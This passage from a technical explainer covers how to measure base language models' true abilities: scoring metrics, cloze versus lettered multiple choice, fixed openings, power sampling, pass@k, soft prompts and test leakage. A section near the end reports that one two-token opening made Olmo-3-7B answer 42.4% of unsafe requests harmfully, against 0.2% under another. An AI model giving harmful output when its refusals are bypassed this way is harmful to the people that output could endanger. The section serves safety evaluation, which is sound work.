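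They also used the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities given to the options, and it improved before the threshold. But the models still scored no better than 0.75, which a model gets by giving each of four options 25%. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right one. An evaluator who looked only at the trend would have mistaken this for progress on the task.

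The threshold on MMLU might partly reflect when the models learned to handle multiple-choice questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same models improved smoothly from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt. The researchers did not report continuous scores for GSM8K, so their results don't show how much of its flat stretch comes from exact-match scoring.

Other evidence comes from much smaller models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that differed only in their random starting point. They still fell into separate clusters when scored on a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

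Critics have also questioned how Schaeffer and colleagues identified jumps. One of their methods divides the full range of scores by the typical score difference between models of neighboring sizes and looks for a result above 100. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give only 8.5, despite the obvious jump from 20% to 90%. The hand-labeled cases behind the 92% figure do not depend on this method.

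The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, reported jumps in performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, and looking at easy and hard problems separately before claiming a jump. The same checks are useful for a low score, whether or not the metric explains the jumps. If the continuous score is also flat, the model probably isn't making gradual progress that exact match misses.

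### Cloze and lettered scoring

On multiple-choice tests, a low score often has a simpler cause, which is that the model can't use the answer letters. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the letters:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. helium
 D. nitrogen
Answer:
```

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question and "Answer:". The evaluator appends each option's text in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of that option's tokens. The numbers below are an invented example for a small base model.

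| Option | Probability of the letter | Log-probability of the text | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 34% | −2.8 | −0.40 |
| carbon dioxide | 26% | −3.3 | −0.22 |
| helium | 21% | −7.7 | −1.10 |
| nitrogen | 19% | −4.5 | −0.50 |

Lettered scoring selects oxygen. If the model splits its probability over the letters in about the same way for every question, it will score about 25% on the whole test. Total log-probability also selects oxygen, partly because "carbon dioxide" has more tokens and each token lowers the total. Dividing each total by the number of characters in the answer, including the space before it, corrects for this and selects carbon dioxide.

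Another correction subtracts the log-probability the model gives to the same text after "Answer:" alone, with no question. This helps when the right answer has unusual wording, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of "bathtub". Cloze scoring doesn't work for an option like "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't include the other options.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation standard from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 15 base models both ways with five examples in the prompt. The table shows scores for seven of them on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and on MMLU.

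| Base model | ARC-Easy, letters | ARC-Easy, cloze | MMLU, letters | MMLU, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 24.9 | 72.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0 | 78.9 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3 | 80.6 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6 | 75.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.6 | 84.0 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.4 | 86.6 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7 | 89.6 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

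Falcon-7B appears to know no school science when it has to answer with letters, yet it gets four in five of the same questions right with cloze scoring. Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, TinyLlama-1.1B, RPJ-INCITE-7B and MPT-7B show the same pattern. Size doesn't fully explain which models can use letters, since StableLM2 can with only 1.6 billion parameters. To answer with a letter, a model has to compare the options and connect the best one to its label, and it may know the answer well before it can do this.

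Strong models show the opposite pattern. On ARC-Challenge, the harder version of ARC-Easy, Llama 3 70B gets 93.7% with lettered scoring and 69.0% with cloze scoring. The better method can also change during training. Early in the training of OLMo-7B-0424, the cloze score on MMLU rose while the lettered score stayed at chance. The lettered score began to rise at around 400 billion tokens and later overtook the cloze score.

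OLMES therefore scores every model with both the cloze and lettered methods and keeps the better result. Keeping the higher score inflates the result slightly, by less than a point on 1,000 questions when the two methods are equally good. Using one method for all models can cause a much larger error. On one leaderboard's cloze scores for ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B (60.2%) is about level with Llama 2 13B (59.4%), but on lettered scores reported under the same test name, Llama 3 8B leads by about 11 points.

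### The early-training competition

Developers want to compare data and designs early in training, when scores on lettered multiple-choice questions are least useful. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference to build science tests that work at this stage. The organizers supplied models of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, with checkpoints from throughout their training. They rewarded tests on which scores rose smoothly, early rankings of models held later in training, and a model trained on scientific text beat one trained on ordinary web pages.

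During the first 200 billion training tokens, the small models scored essentially at random on MMLU with lettered answer choices. The organizers' baseline used a cloze version of the same questions, which produced much smoother curves. Model rankings on the cloze version and on ARC-Easy stayed mostly the same from 200 billion to a trillion tokens.

The winning teams improved on this partly by measuring how strongly a model preferred the right answer. Team Noor used the log-probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. If a model gives 20% to the right answer and 30% to the most likely wrong one, it gets the question wrong. If those figures later become 24% and 26%, accuracy doesn't change, but the difference in log-probability improves from −0.41 to −0.08.

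Comparing the probability of the correct answer with those of the wrong answers seems to matter. Team Shaikespeare tried using only the average log-probability of the correct answer on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and got an overall competition score of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for plain accuracy. As a model gets better at writing fluent scientific text, it may give a higher probability to both right and wrong answers. Subtracting the probability of the wrong answers removes much of that effect.

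Teams Morai and Noor also removed questions on which the models did not improve during training. For Morai, keeping only the best half raised the competition score from 0.72 to 0.80. This is a reasonable way to build a sensitive test for comparing training runs, but it gives a biased estimate of how much science a model knows, because the teams selected questions that models of this kind learn early.

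### Bits per byte and the signal-to-noise ratio

Most free-response tests come with a reference solution, so evaluators can measure the probability a model assigns to it, even though there are no wrong options to compare it with. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the solution's probability given the question, divided by the solution's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens lets evaluators compare models with different tokenizers.

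Suppose a reference solution has 20 tokens and 80 bytes. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.5, its total loss on the solution is 20 bits, or 0.25 bits per byte. If training raises each probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 14.7 bits, or 0.18 bits per byte. The chance of sampling this exact text rises from about one in a million to about one in 27,000, which is still so low that counting exact reproductions would show no progress in practice.

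*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines two quantities for comparing such measures. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores of several models trained with similar computing power, divided by their average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by their average. If models score between 1% and 3% with an average of 2%, the signal is 1. If one model's final checkpoints average 2% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the noise is 0.4 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.5.

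They also measured decision accuracy, which is how often two small models trained on different datasets rank in the same order as two larger models trained on those datasets. Random guessing would give about 50%. The table compares decision accuracy using each test's usual score with decision accuracy using bits per byte, when models of 150 million parameters are used to predict the ranking at 1 billion.

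| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |

At this scale, choosing training data by GSM8K accuracy works no better than chance. Choosing it by bits per byte works much better, with a decision accuracy of 76.7%. But the study defines decision accuracy by comparing rankings on the same measure at both sizes, so small models' bits per byte predict larger models' bits per byte, not necessarily how many problems the larger models will solve.

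Tests with a higher signal-to-noise ratio tended to have higher decision accuracy (a correlation of 0.79). A low ratio can also be a sign of faulty questions. Ten of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios.

### How Olmo 3 uses these measures

OlmoBaseEval, the suite that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3 and published in December 2025, applies these findings. It has 43 tasks in two main parts, an easy suite and a main suite. The easy suite measures bits per byte on tasks with reference answers, and developers use it for small experiments, such as those on models with fewer than a billion parameters. They use the main suite for the final pretraining run and mid-training. It includes mathematics and code problems, for which models generate solutions, and multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The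 developers left four more benchmarks unused until release, to check that they hadn't tuned the model to the suite.

The researchers grouped tasks that rank models similarly and averaged the scores within each group, so that one noisy test would matter less. To find the noisy tests, they compared ten outside base models with the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier Olmo model. They removed BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, because models tended to switch between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no". In the OLMES results, OLMo-1B probably answered mostly "no" on BoolQ when answering with letters. It scored 37.9%, and a model that always answered "no" would score about the same, since roughly 62% of the correct answers are "yes".

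CruxEval asks models to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs. The researchers kept it in the suite because it measures a distinct skill, but they report it separately because it was too noisy to include in the code average. They also replaced 1,000-question subsets with full test sets where they could, and drew more samples per problem on some code tests.

### Finding a solution likely is not the same as producing it

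Likelihood scores can show progress where exact match shows none, but they can't prove that a model can solve a problem. When an evaluator measures the probability of a reference solution, the model predicts each token after the correct earlier ones. In the baker's problem, it is given "6 * 15 = 90" and may then assign a high probability to "90 - 72 = 18". When it has to write the solution itself, it may start with "6 * 15 = 80" and base the remaining steps on that mistake.

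Much of a solution's text is also ordinary wording. Suppose a 20-token solution has 17 wording tokens and three numbers the model must compute, each a single token. If the model gives each wording token a probability of 0.7 and each number 0.1, its total loss on the solution is 18.7 bits. Training then raises the probability of each wording token to 0.95 but leaves the numbers at 0.1. The loss falls by 40% to 11.2 bits, but the chance of getting all three numbers right is still one in a thousand.

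A model can assign a high likelihood to a correct solution mostly because the wording is fluent. To reduce this problem, an evaluator can measure only the tokens that carry the answer, or compare the correct solution with a copy that contains a wrong number. If the model assigns both versions about the same likelihood, the good score mostly reflects fluent wording. A clear preference for the correct version shows that the model can recognize it, but not that it can generate it. A model may also assign a high likelihood to a test solution because the solution was in its training data.

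A model may also be able to solve a problem yet give the reference solution a low probability, because it uses a different method or writes its solutions in a different style. A poor likelihood score is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem, and a good one is mainly a reason to look harder for correct solutions in the model's own outputs.

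## Estimating what the model can do: openings, repeated sampling and light tuning

Evaluators usually improve the prompt to find correct solutions that the ordinary score misses. They can then supply the first words of each output, draw many outputs per problem, or tune the model briefly. Any of these three methods can raise a score by tens of points, but some can also make a model appear to have an ability it doesn't have.

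### Fixing the first two tokens

The opening of an output strongly affects the rest. If a base model starts with "Answer:", a number usually comes next, with no reasoning before it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tested how much a fixed opening can change the output. They supplied the first one or two tokens of every output and let the model continue with its weights unchanged.

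For the base model Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop with a blank line, followed by "Okay". The full stop is there because the prompt's last sentence lacks one, so the model tends to begin by supplying it. With the baker's problem, the model would continue from roughly this text:

```
A baker fills 6 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 72 of
the rolls. How many rolls remain?
Put the answer on its own line after "Answer:".
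```

Okay
```

With this opening, Olmo-3-7B solved 78% of MATH-500 in one attempt, compared with 42% without it. A version that Olmo's developers had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning solved 75%. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt, without and with its own opening. The prompt for Qwen3-14B was different from the one for the other four models.

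| Base model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.2 → 77.9 | 45.1 → 85.9 | 50.2 → 69.8 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8 → 85.2 | 85.0 → 94.3 | 84.0 → 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.6 → 65.6 | 63.9 → 69.3 | 73.8 → 80.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 → 86.6 | 84.4 → 94.7 | 86.3 → 82.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3 → 50.6 | 7.6 → 68.0 | 17.2 → 21.8 |

SmolLM3-3B is the clearest example of a misleadingly low score. It solves 7.6% of GSM8K problems with the instruction prompt alone and 68% with two more tokens.

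The opening does not always work as well as reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, it raises Olmo-3-7B's score from 12% to 23%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning gets 35%. On GSM8K, the trained version gets 60.5%, well below the base model with its opening, but it solves 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, so its one-attempt score probably also understates what it can do. The trained version is also still sensitive to the prompt. Under a different one, it scores 6.3% on GSM8K without the opening and 71.7% with it.

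Instructions suit base models poorly, so the opening might help only by making up for a bad prompt. Wang and colleagues also tried it after four worked examples, the standard remedy. Olmo-3-7B solved 38.8% of MATH-500 with the examples alone and 67.5% with the opening added. Olmo-3-32B went from 44.4% to 87.0%, so the examples alone drew out only about half of what it could do. This may be because the model copies the examples' short solutions, while the opening leads it to write longer ones and check its work along the way. SmolLM3 gained nothing from its opening once it had the examples.

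### Finding an opening without the answer key

As with prompts, choosing an opening on the test set would inflate the score. Wang and colleagues avoid this with a search that uses 30 problems from the MATH training set and none of their answers. They first list the 20 openings of at most two tokens that the model is most likely to write. For each opening they sample 16 outputs per problem, extract the final answers, and measure how much these agree, using the entropy

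H = −Σ p·log₂ p

where p is the share of the 16 outputs that give a particular answer. If 14 outputs answer 18 and two answer 72, H is 0.54 bits. If the outputs split evenly over four answers, H is 2 bits. The opening with the lowest average entropy wins. For Olmo-3-7B it averaged 0.44 bits, compared with 1.46 bits with no opening.

This calculation treats all outputs without a readable answer as if they gave the same answer. An opening that produced only such outputs would therefore have perfect agreement, so the search drops any opening that raises the share of these outputs by more than ten percentage points.

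A model can make the same mistake 16 times, so its answers can agree and still be wrong. To see how much this matters, the researchers used the answer key to score 500 openings on MATH-500. The one their search had picked came eighth, 1.1 points behind the best. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model with one prompt. For SmolLM3, the search's candidates did not include "Okay", which the model is unlikely to write on its own. "Okay" after a blank line would have raised its HumanEval score from 17% to 46%, while the chosen opening raised it only to 22%.

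The search takes 20 × 30 × 16 = 9,600 outputs, about seven times the number of problems in the GSM8K test set. An evaluator has to run it once for each model and prompt, and using the opening after that takes almost no extra compute.

### Does the model just write more?

The opening lengthened Olmo-3-7B's average output from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, and more room to reason could by itself explain a higher score. Several controls count against this explanation. Ten openings containing randomly drawn tokens also lengthened the outputs, but their scores ranged from 27% to 47%. When the researchers cut all outputs to the same length and regraded them, the chosen opening was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. They also tested the model without an opening by taking the most common answer from several outputs, and it needed nine outputs and 6.7 times as many tokens to match a single output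 with the opening.

A better explanation is that the ordinary score averages over different ways of responding. Without a fixed opening, 29% of Olmo-3-7B's outputs began with the blank line, and 71.6% of those were right. Another 56% began with a single line break, which often led straight to an answer, and 24.8% of those were right. The remaining 15% were right 45.6% of the time. The average is

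0.29 × 71.6 + 0.56 × 24.8 + 0.15 × 45.6 = 41.5%

which is the score in this run. The good outputs might simply have come from the easier problems, but on the 340 problems where the model began in both ways, outputs with the blank line were still right 47 points more often than the others.

Reinforcement learning seems to work largely by changing this mix. It raised the probability of the full opening from 14% to 65%. The base model solved 77.7% of the problems when it continued openings written by the trained model, while the trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued openings written by the base model.

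### The "chicken" experiment

"Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data, which suggests that the model learned to associate the word with careful solutions. To test this, Wang and colleagues reran a shortened version of mid-training, with 10 billion tokens, on edited data. In one run they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The table gives the resulting models' MATH-500 scores with each word placed after the blank line.

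| Mid-training data | No opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "okay" became "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| "Question:" also became "Okay," | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

With the original data, a model that has to start with "Chicken" may invent a problem about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, it solves the problem it was given, which raises its GSM8K score with "Chicken" from 2.2% to 60.6%. After the second edit, starting with "Okay" leads it to write a new question, and its score falls to almost zero.

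"Okay" kept its effect after the first edit, even though the word no longer appeared in the mid-training data. It had already helped before mid-training, so the model had probably learned part of the association from ordinary pretraining text.

An opening works because of what followed it in a particular model's training data, and its meaning matters little. An opening that works well for one model can sharply lower another's score.

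### Where openings don't help

Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing from openings. Under the instruction prompt, 94% of its outputs had no answer that the grader could extract, and it solved 0.5% of MATH-500. The best opening the researchers tried raised its score to 2.0%. Four worked examples raised it to 18.7%, and adding an opening to those examples lowered it to between 15% and 17%. For a model like this, the evaluator has to find a usable prompt first.

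Olmo and SmolLM3, the two models with edited training data, were trained on many reasoning examples with similar openings before their release as base models. Older base models were probably trained on far fewer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions when given a bare question, gained only 2 to 3 points from the opening chosen for it.

The openings transferred to code with mixed results. The researchers chose every opening using mathematics problems and then tested it on HumanEval. The Olmo models improved under both prompts, but the two Qwen models gained 4 to 7 points under one prompt and lost about 4 under the other. Choosing the opening using code problems, such as MBPP's training set, would be a better test.

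### Letting the first token vary

An evaluator can also choose a different start for each problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models only "Q:", the question and "A:". When the models always wrote the most likely token, they usually went straight to an answer. Wang and Zhou therefore took the ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue from each one.

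One GSM8K problem is to find the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, answered $60 when it started with its most likely first token. Starting instead with the tenth most likely token, it began "We can calculate", worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, $64.

Wang and Zhou choose among the ten outputs without the answer key by measuring the model's confidence in each one's answer. For each token of the answer, they subtract the probability of the second most likely token from that of the most likely one, then average the differences. The wrong answer, $60, had a confidence of 0.03, and the right answer, $64, had 0.99. This method raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K score from 9.9% to 25.1% and PaLM-2 Large's from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of the instruction-tuned PaLM-2 Large.

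Ordinary sampling helped much less, because most of the outputs still began with a direct answer. Using the most common answer from ten random outputs, Mistral scored 12.9% and PaLM-2 Large 40.6%. Choosing the most probable of the ten branched outputs lowered accuracy. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with its single most likely output, 37% with the most probable of the ten, and 72% with the most confident answer.

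### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Other researchers have nevertheless had success by favoring probable outputs. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raise the probability of each complete output to a power α greater than 1, rescale the results to add up to 1, and sample from the new distribution. They report that single outputs sampled this way from a base model match, and sometimes beat, those of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

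This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a solution with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete output has a probability of 6%. After B it has only one, so that output has a probability of 40%. A temperature of 0.25 raises the two token probabilities to the fourth power, and A is picked 84% of the time. Setting α = 4 raises the probabilities of the complete outputs to the fourth power, and B is picked 99.5% of the time. The method therefore favors a start that leads to one high-probability solution over a start that leads to many low-probability ones.

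Computing this exactly would require the probability of every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting part of an output and deciding whether to keep the new version, based mostly on probability.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) compares a faster version of this approach with simpler methods. The figures are for the Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH-500.

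| Method | Solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% |
| Most probable of 16 outputs, per token | 67.2% |
| 16 outputs, copying the four most probable every 64 tokens | 70.0% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% |

About three quarters of the gain comes from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, all the methods scored between 29.7% and 32.2%, compared with 28.6% for ordinary sampling. An evaluator who samples at temperature 1 should therefore try a lower temperature before more elaborate methods.

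When Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the sharpened distribution more exactly, the Qwen base model collapsed into very short outputs. Short outputs tend to have higher total probability, as they do in cloze scoring. This probably also explains why the most probable output did so badly in Wang and Zhou's experiments, where the prompt allowed a bare number as the whole answer.

### Many attempts at each problem

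All these methods produce one answer per problem, so their scores can be compared with ordinary ones, but pass@k scores can't be, because identifying the successful attempt requires the answer key. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, at values of k up to 1,024. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and the harder Omni-MATH.

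| Model | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.5 | 96.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 74.4 | 97.2 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 450 training steps | 76.3 | 95.4 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training more than doubled the one-attempt scores, but given enough attempts, the base model could already solve nearly all the same problems, and on Omni-MATH it solved more than the trained model. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on several mathematics tests, with Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen models, and concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model trained with a teacher's guidance on the hardest problems scored higher than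 the base model at both one and 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues' result doesn't set a fixed ceiling for later training.

The base model's low one-attempt score comes partly from the prompt. The researchers deliberately left out solved examples, and they note that the base models often wrote badly formatted or meaningless outputs. Many attempts make up for this, because a model that produces a usable format in only one of 20 outputs still makes about 13 usable attempts in 256.

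A model can also have a high pass@256 and be very unreliable. If it solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 256 is 1 − 0.99^256, or 92%. So pass@256 counts many such problems as solved. It can't stand in for c in the earlier formula, because c counts problems solved in one attempt.

Pass@k also doesn't limit what a model could do with a better prompt. SmolLM3 solved 54.6% of GSM8K problems within 16 attempts without its opening, and 68.0% in a single attempt with it.

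### The problem of lucky guesses

Allowing many attempts also rewards guessing. Suppose a model can't solve a problem at all, but 1% of its wrong solutions happen to end in the right number. The same arithmetic gives it a 15% chance of credit within 16 attempts and a 92% chance within 256. Lucky guesses can raise GSM8K scores in this way because many of the answers are small whole numbers. On a four-option test, 16 blind guesses include the right option 99% of the time, so pass@k is useless for such tests.

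Yue and colleagues replied to this objection by reading solutions. They took the GSM8K problems that the base model got right in fewer than 5% of attempts, where lucky guesses should be most common. Of these 25 problems, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Lucky guesses on all 25 could hardly have changed the result, because they make up less than 2% of the test.

The evidence from the AIME is thinner. The researchers first asked the model for answers without any reasoning and removed the problems it could sometimes guess, which left 18 of 30. Seven of those were problems the base model solved only rarely. The researchers found sound reasoning for five of the seven, called one ambiguous and rejected one.

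Their standard for sound reasoning seems to have been lenient. In one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is right. The model used the right method and wasn't guessing blindly, but a strict marker would not have accepted the solution.

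Lucky guesses are less of a problem with code, because a program is much less likely to pass a set of unit tests by luck than a numeric answer is to match the correct one. The code experiments by Yue and colleagues started from models that were already tuned, but Wang and colleagues report figures for base models. Without any opening, Olmo-3-7B solved 50% of HumanEval in one attempt and 91% within 16, and SmolLM3 went from 17% to 69%. Some of those programs would fail stricter tests, but most of the gain is probably real.

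An evaluator can correct a mathematics score by hand. Suppose a model solves 176 of 200 problems (88%) within 64 attempts, but solves 30 of them in fewer than 5% of attempts. The evaluator reads the solutions marked correct for those 30 problems and finds a sound one for 21. Removing the other nine lowers the score to 167 problems (83.5%).

### Soft prompts

Instead of searching for wording that works, an evaluator can train a soft prompt, which is made of vectors rather than words. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt puts a handful of extra vectors in front of those for the question. Training adjusts these extra vectors, but not the model's weights, to make solutions in the benchmark's format more likely.

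Erkan's team trained ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from each benchmark's training set. Training takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. The vectors contain roughly 42,000 numbers, or 0.0006% of the model's size.

To check whether the vectors taught the models anything, the team tracked two scores across seven models and seven datasets. The share of outputs in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%, while the share that contained the right answer in any format stayed flat. The team concluded that soft prompts bring out the models' existing knowledge without adding to it.

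That conclusion is plausible, but on open questions the second score could miss a real improvement. Before tuning, a base model may ramble through several problems and mention many numbers, which gives it more chances of accidental credit. After tuning, it writes one solution and stops. If the lost accidental credit balanced a real improvement, the score would stay flat. The team's tuned output for the seashell problem also contains calculator notes such as `<<2*12=24>>`, which come from GSM8K's own solutions. So the vectors can change how a model writes out its steps, and that might affect how often it gets them right.

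The team also compared the base models' rankings with their ranking after full tuning. The zero-shot ranking was about 11 swaps of neighboring models away from the fully tuned one. If the comparison included all seven models, a random order would be 10.5 swaps away on average, so the zero-shot ranking gave almost no information about the fully tuned one. The ranking with soft prompts was much closer to the fully tuned ranking.

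### Revealing an ability or teaching one

A fixed opening can't teach a model mathematics, because it doesn't change the weights and contains nothing about how to solve a problem. It is less clear whether solved examples in the prompt teach the model. Wang and Zhou found that base models could often produce their own step-by-step solutions to ordinary mathematics questions, but rarely to complicated artificial tasks. On those tasks, the models imitated the procedure shown in the examples, which is closer to teaching.

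Tuning the weights can teach a model new skills, but it can also raise scores just by revealing skills the model already has. Wang and colleagues used ten mathematics prompts, without solutions, to change a single weight matrix in Olmo-3-7B so that the model would begin with its best opening about 95% of the time. The edited model scored about 78% on MATH-500, the same as when the opening was supplied, and its ability to predict ordinary web text hardly changed. Talwar and colleagues point to earlier work in which reinforcement learning on one example produced most of the gain usually attributed to training on thousands. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so that training must have drawn mainly on what the model already knew.

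Distillation, or tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one, seems more likely to teach the model something new. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The tuned version solved clearly more problems at every number of attempts. This is good evidence of new ability but not proof, since an opening raised the share of GSM8K problems SmolLM3 solved within 16 attempts from 55% to 96% without teaching it anything.

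Brief fine-tuning on a few hundred solutions could reveal an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, so the evaluator needs controls. One is to check whether the base model had ever solved the problems that the tuned model newly solves. Yue and colleagues did this for the 2024 AIME. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the version trained by reinforcement learning solved. Another control is to tune on examples that have the same format but trivial content. A third is to give the full tuning to a model that should lack the ability, such as an early training checkpoint.

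Suppose a base model scores 6% on GSM8K, and 41% after 80 steps of tuning on 640 training solutions. The evaluator repeats the tuning with 640 one-step sums, each written out and ending in four hash signs and a number, and the model scores 37%. An early checkpoint given the full tuning goes from 2% to 5%. Most of the 35-point gain must then come from an ability the model already had, because one-step sums can't have taught it to solve problems with several steps. The remaining four points are about two standard errors, so they could be noise. The model could also have learned from the real solutions how to solve more problems, or how long a solution should be.

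If the early checkpoint had risen to 30%, the evaluator would have to conclude that the tuning itself teaches a lot, and the 41% would be little evidence of what the original model could do.

### Leaked test problems

Every method in this section can also bring out a memorized solution. This is a serious concern for the several results above that use Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many of those problems word for word. A solution that the model saw only once or twice in training might turn up in one of 256 attempts, so the 96.2% for the Qwen2.5-7B base model may partly reflect memorization.

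Leaked test problems are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues also found it with Llama-3.1-8B, which shows little sign of having memorized MATH-500. In the study of openings, Olmo-3-7B gained 11 points on both the 2024 and the 2025 AIME, but it came out after both contests, so its training data could include problems from either.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote a new set of problems, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and ran many models on both sets with the same five examples in the prompt. Some models did up to 13% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families showed the most consistent drops. The leading models of the time showed little difference.

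Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own problems tended to have larger drops, but this explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.32). The researchers suggest that some developers had also trained on similar problems, or had used benchmark scores to choose which checkpoint to release. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many new problems. Inflation of this size matters when comparing two good models, but it's far too small to explain a rise like SmolLM3's from 8% to 68%.

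An evaluator can check whether a particular model has memorized the problems by repeating the elicitation with changed numbers. If the baker fills seven trays instead of six, the answer is 33, and a model that has memorized the original will tend to write 18. Suppose a model scores 44% on GSM8K after elicitation and 41% on 200 altered problems. The 3-point gap is smaller than the second score's standard error of 3.5 points, so it is no sign of a leak. A score of 15% on the altered problems would mean that most of the apparent ability was memory.

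### Why safety evaluators care

Safety evaluators test whether a model could help someone do harm, such as carry out a cyberattack, and developers may use the result to decide on a release. Underestimating the model is more dangerous here than overestimating it, because a determined user may later find the opening or the tuning that the evaluators missed. On 200 unsafe requests, Wang and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful response 42.4% of the time when its output began with "Okay" and a comma, but 0.2% of the time when it began with the full stop, the blank line and "Okay". An evaluator who tried only the second opening would have judged the model nearly harmless. The forum post *Soft prompts for evaluation measuring conditional distance* recommends soft prompts for safety evaluations, arguing that an ability can hardly stay hidden from the same kind of optimization that produced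 it. That seems right for abilities that some input can elicit, but training a soft prompt requires examples of the behavior, and a failed search doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

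## Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version

Suppose a base model scores 8% on GSM8K and its instruction-tuned version scores 78%, with the same instruction prompt and extraction rule. A gain like this can have several sources, most of which are not new abilities, so it doesn't by itself show that tuning taught the model arithmetic.

Instruction tuning can raise the score by improving the form of the answers, if the base model already reaches the right number but leaves out the answer marker or runs on into another problem. In the earlier formula, r rises and c stays the same. Tuning can also get the model to reason before it answers, which helps if the base model can work through the steps but often jumps straight to a number. This gain can be large, since Wang and colleagues brought a base model level with its reinforcement-trained version on MATH-500 using only a two-token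 opening. The tuning data may also contain thousands of school word problems like those in the test. The model does learn from this practice, but what it learns may not carry over to other tasks. The tuned model has a new ability only if it solves problems that the base model couldn't solve with any reasonable prompt.

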